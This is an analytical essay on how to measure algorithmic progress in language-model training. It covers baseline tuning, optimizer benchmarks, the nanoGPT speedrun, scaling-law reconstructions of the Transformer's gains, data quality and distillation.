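Researchers have more reason to tune a method they propose than the older one they compare it with, so part of the apparent gain may come from tuning. Papers had reported that several newer recurrent networks outperformed the LSTM. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned the LSTM and these newer designs with the same automatic search, and the ordinary LSTM performed better.

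In 2020 Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes parameters from a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. They could not determine how much the field had progressed because the papers used so many different networks, data sets and measures of success.

A well-tuned baseline can also become a poor one when conditions change. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the recipe of Melis and colleagues, which includes dropout, the random switching off of parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small collection of text. Dropout worsened performance on plentiful web text, where a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with it and 5.9 without it. Copying the old recipe exactly would have added that difference to the Transformer's measured advantage.

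Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters could shrink the gaps they measured. They found little published work on training LSTMs at different sizes, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Tuning has shrunk a similar gap before. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

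### Do claimed optimizer speedups survive?

Optimizers are a good test of the problem because researchers have proposed so many. Papers commonly claim that a new optimizer trains a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the usual AdamW baseline was weak. Several earlier papers had used GPT-3's training recipe for it. Raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

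They then tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped. The best settings differ between optimizers. The best weight decay, which sets how strongly training shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would handicap at least one of them.

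After tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW for models with up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's. Muon did best with about 20 to 80 training tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron did better at 160.

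Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay changed with model size according to rules the researchers derived. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. They suspect that this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

Their explanation could apply to the result from Wen and colleagues, who extrapolated the hyperparameters for their largest models from smaller ones and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings may therefore have been less suitable. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the gap between 1.4x and 1.1x corresponds to little more than 1 percent of the loss by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb. In both studies, well-tuned comparisons give gains much smaller than 2x,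 but neither shows how much of the gain remains at the model sizes that companies train.

Another careful comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the rankings to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The other team tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier estimates of how to adjust the parameters, which favors AdEMAMix and Mars because they are good at averaging out noise. Each ranking may be right for different hardware, since large batches suit developers with many chips.

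An optimizer's name does not fully specify what researchers tested, because details within the method also matter. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) tuned each optimizer separately on a model with 124 million parameters. SOAP reached a loss of 3.305 and AdamW 3.370, a difference consistent with a gain of roughly 1.4x. Shampoo reached 3.379, slightly worse than AdamW, although it had performed well for Qiu and colleagues. The later experiment left out grafting, which borrows the size of each adjustment from another optimizer.

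Finally, an optimizer that needs fewer training steps does not always finish sooner. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by the number of tokens they needed, reasoning that a good implementation adds less than 10 percent overhead to each step. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) studied a different kind of model and found that a pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon as with AdamW, and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. Muon and SOAP lost most of their advantage when the comparison was based on running time.

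### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides the most detailed record of small innovations. Contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text, the level of a 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) publishes the code and time of each record. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

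The log credits each record with the time it saved. These entries show the range:

| Record | Change | Time saved | Speedup | Log share of the 31x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate and rotary encodings | 13.6 minutes | 1.43x | 10% |
| 3 | Muon | 6.5 minutes | 1.26x | 7% |
| 5 | New activation function and three other changes | 7.1 minutes | 1.47x | 11% |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, a programming library | 1.1 minutes | 1.09x | 3% |
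| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to run attention, with longer passages | 2.2 minutes | 1.43x | 10% |
| 18 | Lower limit on the model's output scores | 10 seconds | 1.05x | 1% |
| 38 | Faster calculation inside Muon | 0.4 seconds | 1.003x | 0.1% |

Measuring records by the time they saved gives early ones too much credit. Record 12 saved more time than all 57 records after number 20 combined, although those 57 doubled the speed. On a log scale, none of the first 41 records accounts for more than 11 percent of the total, and the one with the largest share combined four changes.

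METR's analysis supports the refinement view, at least for this contest. A researcher there used an AI coding tool to classify the records by how original the idea was. Simple or moderately difficult changes produced about 21x of the 31x, or almost 90 percent of the gain on a log scale. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. The contest began with a working Transformer, long after the changes that people usually call paradigm shifts, so it measures how far refinement can go within one paradigm.

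### How much credit Muon deserves

Muon is the contest's best-known invention, and Chinese developers have since used it or a variant of it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. How much credit it gets depends heavily on which records are counted. The record that introduced it improved the time by 1.26x. Record 4 refined it, and record 6 spread its extra calculations across the chips. Counting those two as well raises the figure to about 1.63x.

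Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, rearranged the contest's changes to get a cleaner comparison. He gave both optimizers a modern network and tuned each one. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with AdamW and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a 1.68x speedup. This is still not a pure ablation, because the AdamW version used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens, while the Muon version limited the model's output scores. Srivastava did not have the computing power to remove these differences through tuning.

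The experiment also showed that the log's AdamW baseline was weak. The log's best AdamW time is 31.4 minutes, because contestants stopped using AdamW once they had Muon. Most of the later changes also help AdamW, and together they made it about three times as fast. Someone who compared the 31.4-minute time with a recent record would credit Muon with many improvements that came from other changes.

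### Repairs, noise and failed attempts

Individual entries have similar problems. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported a saving of 5.6 seconds in January 2026. About 5.1 seconds came from a new way of representing pairs of adjacent tokens, and 0.5 from fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced. The earlier invention was therefore worth more than its entry suggests, and the later entry includes credit for the repair. The new record also adjusted the schedule and the number of training steps.

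Recent gains are close to the limits of measurement. Some of records 22 to 25 saved less than a second out of three minutes. Contestants normally have to show, with repeated runs, that their average loss meets the target of 3.28, but the organisers waived this test for changes that affected only the software's speed. They later discovered that at least two of these four records, and probably all four, had finished at about 3.281. They kept the records because they thought an unrelated change in settings was responsible.

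*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how much work one such gain can take. The student who wrote it and two classmates tried about two dozen ideas, most of which made the result worse. The one that worked removes the part of attention's output that only repeats information the network already has about the current token. The network learns how strongly to apply this correction. The correction lowered the loss enough to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. The shorter schedule alone saved 1.64 seconds but missed the target. The correction added back about 1.09 seconds, leaving a gain of 0.55 seconds on an 80-second run. The students needed ten runs of each version to be confident that the gain was real.

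djdumpling concludes that additions have an unfair advantage over replacements. A replacement must beat a component that experts have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. The speedrun may therefore reject a better component because nobody has retuned the rest of the system for it. Its short runs also exclude some methods. The students tried AdEMAMix, one of the optimizers that did well in the 2025 benchmark, but it relies on a slow average that needs far more than 1,500 steps to become useful.

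The log contains only successes, so readers can't tell how many attempts a gain required. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, considers it better evidence than papers on new optimizers, and varunneal quotes him: "I only trust speedruns." He has a point about tuning, because every contestant has a reason to make the current record as fast as possible, and that record is the next contestant's baseline. However, success in the contest does not guarantee a similar gain elsewhere. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 of that size on a reasoning test at 2.5 times lower cost than the standard reproduction. On the small model, that version had been about 3.5 times as fast.

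### What a compute multiplier leaves out

Some innovations make training more reliable without saving much compute in runs that succeed. Gundlach and colleagues put RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules in this group. Their comparison of optimizers shows why reliability matters. They measured AdamW's 1.67x gain over SGD with batches of 64 passages, a size that suits SGD. With batches of more than 128, they found it almost impossible to train increasingly large Transformers with SGD. Large batches let many chips share the work, so for a developer who needs large batches, AdamW is worth far more than 1.67x.

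The methods for handling long texts described earlier also show no gain when the test passages are 128 tokens long. With longer passages, the measured gain depends on their length, and no single length is correct.

Counting operations leaves out improvements in how fast chips perform them. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same result as ordinary attention but can run much faster because it moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. Its compute-equivalent gain is only about 1x. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each speedrun record. He concluded that improvements of this kind contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest, and that nearly all the rest of the speedup came from needing fewer operations.

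That figure may be too low. Several records in the log mainly made the same operations faster, and three of these changes alone (spreading Muon's calculations across the chips, upgrading PyTorch and using less precise numbers) give a combined speedup of 1.33x. Either other changes made the chips less efficient, or the estimated operation counts are wrong. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for sixteen later changes and classes 9 of the 28 seconds saved as engineering.

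The contest also started with software that was already fast, so it leaves out earlier gains in speed. METR compares two estimates of progress since the original GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. But Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707x on fixed hardware, including gains from FlashAttention and lower-precision numbers, while Gundlach estimates a total reduction in cost of about 75x.

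Gundlach argues that much engineering work is valuable because it makes larger models possible, rather than because it makes a given model cheaper. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers need methods for dividing it among many chips. An ablation on a small model would show no benefit from these methods. Removing them from a large model would make training impossible, so the measured gain would have no finite value.

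Innovations that add new abilities are also hard to measure. Instruction tuning trains a model to carry out requests, and constitutional AI trains it to follow a set of written principles. Both make a model much more useful, but neither reduces the compute needed to predict ordinary text, so a measure based on pretraining loss misses their contribution. A benchmark can capture it, but the size of the measured gain depends on the benchmark's tasks.

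## Whether an innovation's gain grows with compute

Researchers usually run ablations on small models, because repeating the largest training runs for every component would be too expensive. The results of these ablations apply to large models only if a change saves the same fraction of compute at every budget. Many refinements seem to behave roughly this way. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so its share of past progress depends on the compute budget used to measure it.

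### Why a gain can grow

Reducible loss is the part of a model's loss above E, the level that no model can beat. Suppose that an old method has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) and a new one has bC^(−β), where C is training compute. The constants a and b set the height of each curve, and the exponents α and β set how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. To find the gain, we ask how much compute C′ the new method needs to match the old method at C:

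bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is C/C′, so

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If the new curve is steeper (β greater than α), the gain grows with compute. If it is flatter, the gain shrinks, and a change that helps small models eventually harms large ones.

For a numerical example, let a = 20, α = 0.06, b = 41.8 and β = 0.08. The gain is then C^0.25 divided by 10,000:

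| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method, for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP | 10^13 FLOP | 0.1x |
| 10^16 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 1x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100x |

A researcher who tried the new method at 10^12 FLOP would reject it, and one who tried it at 10^16 would see no benefit. Every further 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten, with no change to the method.

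When a gain grows with compute, the gain at a given budget also depends on whether that budget is for the old method or the new one. In the formula, C is the old method's compute. A developer who uses 10^22 FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have taken 10^24 with the old one, a gain of 100x. But a developer who planned to use 10^22 FLOP with the old method could get the same result from the new one with about 3 × 10^20, a gain of only 32x.

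### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed sorting innovations by whether their gain grows with compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. They wanted to find out whether restrictions on advanced chips would stop progress, since a developer with few chips could still use compute-independent advances.

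They classified seven innovations and estimated the gain from each using published results. They then tested five of them on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated the gain from the number of steps a model with the innovation needed to match the baseline's final loss. If the model never reached that loss, they compared it with the baseline at the best loss it did reach.

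| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Rotary encodings | Independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
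| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1x | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Last three together | Independent | None given | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some earlier tokens. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, which mainly speeds up text generation after training.

The two compute-dependent methods harmed the small model and had measured gains close to 1x on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted. But neither gain exceeded 1x, so the experiment does not show that the methods become useful at scale. The result for sparse attention on the larger model also looks inconsistent. Its final loss was 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542, which by the paper's own formula implies a gain of at least 1x, but the table lists 0.96x.

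The results for compute-independent methods fit the definition less well. The gain from rotary encodings and layer normalisation fell when the model roughly doubled in size, and the joint gain of the three methods fell by almost half. The short runs could have caused these drops, since a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps. If they didn't, these refinements save less compute as models grow.

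The estimates from published results are also rough. The 50x figure for the Transformer comes from comparing it with an ensemble, which takes more compute to train because it combines several translation networks. The 11x figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at no more than about 2x.

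Sanderson and colleagues explain the Transformer's dependence on compute partly by its ability to process all the tokens of a passage at once, while a recurrent network must process them in order. Processing tokens in parallel made large training runs practical because it saves time. But it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it cannot explain why a Transformer's loss falls faster with each additional operation than a recurrent network's.

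### The Transformer's lead at different sizes

Gundlach and colleagues measured the curves directly by training three kinds of model on the same web text: a modern Transformer, an older Transformer without four later refinements, and an LSTM. The Transformers ranged from 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train and the largest LSTM about half as much.

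They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. At each of eleven sizes they tried eight learning rates in short runs, estimated the best one, and fitted a rule for how it changes with size. They then trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each amount of compute they took the lowest loss that any model of that kind had reached, and fitted a curve to those points. With E set at 1.9, the curves were:

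| Model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |

The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter than the other two. The table below shows how much compute the LSTM and the older Transformer need to reach the same loss, calculated from these curves. The leads are approximate because the published constants are rounded. The first lead is about 6x in the paper.

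| Loss | LSTM | Older Transformer | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 7x |
| 4.8 | 9 × 10^16 FLOP | 7 × 10^15 FLOP | 12x |
| 4.0 | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP | 41x |
| 3.0 | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 450x |
| 2.7 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,400x |

Only the first two rows lie within the range of the experiments. The Transformer's lead nearly doubled within that range, which is good evidence that it grows with compute. The other rows assume that both curves continue unchanged.

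The two Transformers have almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements that separate them as a constant gain. They also found little difference in exponent between Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. But taken literally, even the small gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would double the gain from the refinements between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

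The gain from correcting the balance between model size and data also depends on compute. In their 2020 scaling law, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended growing parameters as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In the formula Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the best exponents are about 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wasted by putting both recommendations into the 2022 formula. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical amount of compute for 2023, the older rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. The newer rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for the larger model and 2.12 for the smaller one. With the newer rule, a developer could reach 2.22 with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the correction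 reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP, so the correction gives almost no gain there (close to 1x). The older rule makes models too small below that budget and too large above it, so the gain rises in both directions, to about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and 18x at 10^24. At very large budgets, the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute.

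These figures come from calculations that compare two rules rather than two sets of real models. A developer who never followed the 2020 advice closely gained less from dropping it.

### Reconstructing the gains up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. They multiplied this by rough figures from other research: 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better data sets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The product was 76x, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained at that scale.

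They then extended their curves to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the proportions recommended in 2020 | 352x | 72% |
| Corrected proportions | 3.7x | 16% |
| Refinements and mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360x | 100% |

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930x, and the revision roughly halved it.

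On these figures, two changes account for 88 percent of the log gain, though they could also count as one. The LSTM curve already uses the best model size for each budget, so the 3.7x correction adds nothing to the LSTM's starting point. It restores part of the Transformer's lead that developers lost by following the 2020 rule. If they had chosen the right proportions from the beginning, the whole 88 percent would have been credited to the Transformer.

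The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, but it accounts for about four fifths of that gain on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remainder may come from better data, better tokenizers, many other small innovations or errors in their exponents. Including their rough figures for data sets and tokenizers would bring the total to about 16,000x. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 22,000x is an extrapolation, and Whitfill's comparison with experiments suggests it may be far too high.

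The reconstruction conflicts with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 7x for the Transformer. Much of the difference arises because their equation gave every kind of network the same exponents, so their estimate of the Transformer's gain could not include a lead that grew with compute. Since compute budgets rose every year, that growth could appear in their estimate of yearly progress instead. Some of what looked like steady refinement may therefore have been the growing benefit of the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

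One could still dispute how much credit the Transformer deserves for this growth. Its lead is about 6x in the small experiments and about 1,300x at the 2023 budget with the right proportions. On a log scale, three quarters of the larger lead appears only because developers spent more on compute. That spending would have achieved much less without the Transformer, which would itself have remained only moderately useful at smaller budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would bring from better hardware over the same period.

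The saving of 1,300x is also hypothetical, because it compares the Transformer with an LSTM trained with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute. By the same curves, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using about 230x less compute.

### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

When an innovation's gain grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2x.

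Both rates describe the same models, and no innovation is added during the series, so the 63 percent growth comes entirely from moving along two curves with different slopes. With the older Transformer's exponent, the lead over the LSTM grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.33. If compute rises by 4.1x a year, as it has for notable models, the lead grows by about 59 percent a year, close to the published figure.

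A forecaster who measures progress against the methods of 2012 could therefore report rapid gains in a year when developers learned nothing new. The gains over the LSTM would be real, but they would not lower the cost of the next model for a company that already trains Transformers.

This is less of a problem when the comparison is with recent methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to describe how an AI company would probably measure its own progress. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it estimates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3x. Part of that gain may exist only because the new methods were used with more compute. To remove this part, the company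 could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, so compute budgets grow little in between and the distortion is small. Budgets grew about a millionfold over the decade that Ho and colleagues studied, so the distortion could be much larger there.

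Estimates of how much refinements contribute also depend on the period and compute budget chosen. Patel and Han credit changes to models with only a 3.7x gain between 2019 and 2025, but their period starts after the Transformer appeared, and they tested at 10^19 FLOP, where the two scaling rules agree. Their figure therefore leaves out almost all of the two gains that dominate the reconstruction.

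### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The calculation has to extrapolate the Transformer's curve from about 2 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude. It has to extrapolate the LSTM's curve by about eight, because it estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer. The curves fit the experiments very well, with an error of at most 0.001 in each exponent. But the experiments cover only two orders of magnitude, so the good fit does not guarantee that the curves stay straight when extended this far.

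Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than they measured. If they fix the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x. If they change only the exponent, which also changes the predicted losses within the range they measured, the gain ranges from 17x to 2.16 million x. The narrower range is more useful because it fits the data, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end. Changing their assumed value of E made little difference.

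The division of credit varies much less than the total. If the refinements are worth 2.6x whatever the exponents are, the two large changes account for 85 percent of the log gain when the total is 485x and 91 percent when it is 35,860x. This depends on the 2.6x being right. As the previous section showed, another reading of the same experiments roughly doubles it, and if mixture of experts is worth 7x instead of 2x, the two large changes' share falls to about three quarters.

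The shortage of research on scaling LSTMs is a more serious concern, because thorough tuning at every size might change the LSTM's exponent. That would matter much more than a tuning improvement that halved the compute the LSTM needs at every size, which would halve the total gain but still leave the two large changes with 87 percent of the log gain.

Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs with two layers, which performed worse than those with one at every size and had a flatter scaling curve. Earlier research also favours one layer for small models, but this does not show which design would be best at 10^22 FLOP. Training corrected the LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage, which may have disadvantaged the LSTM. But passages of 128 tokens are short enough to hide part of the Transformer's advantage, so its true lead could be larger.

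An independent study that used the same tokenizer and slightly different data found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, which gives some support to the Transformer curve's exponent of 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different text, and found a much steeper curve, with an exponent of 0.154. The exponents therefore depend on the data as well as the network, and data sets changed a great deal between 2012 and 2023.

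The finding that the Transformer's lead grows with compute is more secure than any particular multiplier. It appears directly in the small experiments and agrees with earlier research that found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers at small scales. It means a small-scale ablation can badly underestimate an innovation's gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might reduce performance in small tests but improve it in large ones, in which case researchers with little compute would never discover them.

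The reconstruction stops at innovations from 2023. Since then, developers have found better ways to increase the number of experts in mixture-of-experts models, and reinforcement learning has become a major part of training. Either could bring gains that grow with compute, but nobody has yet run comparable experiments on them.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

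*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the limit of 10^26 FLOP covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, citing a clarification from Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one line of Claude models, replied that he now thought they had used less. He added that "most" allows exceptions, and he suspects that the largest Claude models did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

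Anthropic benefits from a reputation for efficiency, but its interests conflict. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. He also supports lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

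Kaplan's statement is good evidence that progress since 2023 has not depended only on larger training runs. It also limits how much of that progress the reconstruction can explain. A new Claude model and its predecessor are almost certainly both Transformers, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM cannot explain why the new one is better. The improvement must have another cause, which could be a new innovation whose benefit grows with compute, many small refinements, better data or more reinforcement learning. A low total for training compute is compatible with all of these.

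Figures that Kaplan published with the statement suggest that reinforcement learning was important. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The companies measured loss on different texts, and the index combines results from different test settings, so small differences mean little. But a ten-point rise with almost no change in loss is too large to ignore, and a reconstruction based on pretraining loss would show no gain from the methods that produced it.

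## How much of the gain comes from better data

A new model can outperform its predecessor, with the same kind of network and a similar training budget, because its developers trained it on better data. If this happens often, part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data rather than from refinements or paradigm changes in the models. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains a large part of algorithmic progress, at least since about 2022.

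### The argument for data

In Millidge's experience, few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive effect. The main exceptions he names are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and mid-training, which is training on more carefully chosen text after most of pretraining. Both depend heavily on their data. Developers have moved from almost uncurated web pages to filtered text and to synthetic data, which AI models write. They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge puts the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Some of this work now goes into building environments where models can practice, such as copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites.

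Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Qwen3's developers also used much more data, which takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge believes Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, even with an endless supply of the kind of text it was trained on, but nobody has tested this. He admits he offers no detailed evidence.

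He compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Qwen3 was trained on vast numbers of problems like those in benchmarks. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. His argument is therefore mainly about benchmark scores. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the related point that better training data should raise benchmark scores but do little for perplexity on a fixed text. If so, data could explain much of the 6x and 16x a year that researchers found using benchmarks, but less of the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues found using perplexity.

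The Epoch AI writer finds the argument persuasive. His best guess of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to account for it. But he is not sure that data explains the rest of the gain, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

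The spending figures are weaker evidence. One sceptic points out that AI companies seem to spend far more on researchers and experiments than on data from human experts. Anthropic does not appear to have hired many mathematicians or security specialists to produce such data, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and security. This is evidence against the view that data bought from experts is the main cause of the gains, but not against the view that filtering or synthetic data is.

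### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token, so the student learns more from each example. For "this is the beginning of a beautiful", the teacher might give high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to "future" and "story". Developers can also have the teacher write text for the student to train on, which makes distillation a source of synthetic data.

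*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. It describes a student model with 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT, a 2018 language model, that kept 97 percent of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Epoch AI cites it as a thirty- to fortyfold saving because the student supposedly took only 3 percent of BERT's training compute. That figure seems to come instead from the paper's comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that trained on 1,024 chips for a day, while the student trained on 8 chips for about 90 hours. Since the 97 percent is relative to BERT's score and the 3 percent is relative to RoBERTa's chip time, the two figures do not combine into a compute-equivalent gain.

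Even a correct comparison would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^25 FLOP and then a student with 10^23, and that the student would have needed 10^24 without the teacher. Researchers who count only the student's compute measure a 10x gain. If they also count the teacher's, the total is about ten times what ordinary training would have taken. If a hundred students share the teacher, each student's total, including its share of the teacher's compute, is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the gain is 5x.

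In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. Ordinary training was better when they had to train a teacher for a single student. Some students also did worse when the teacher became too good for them to imitate.

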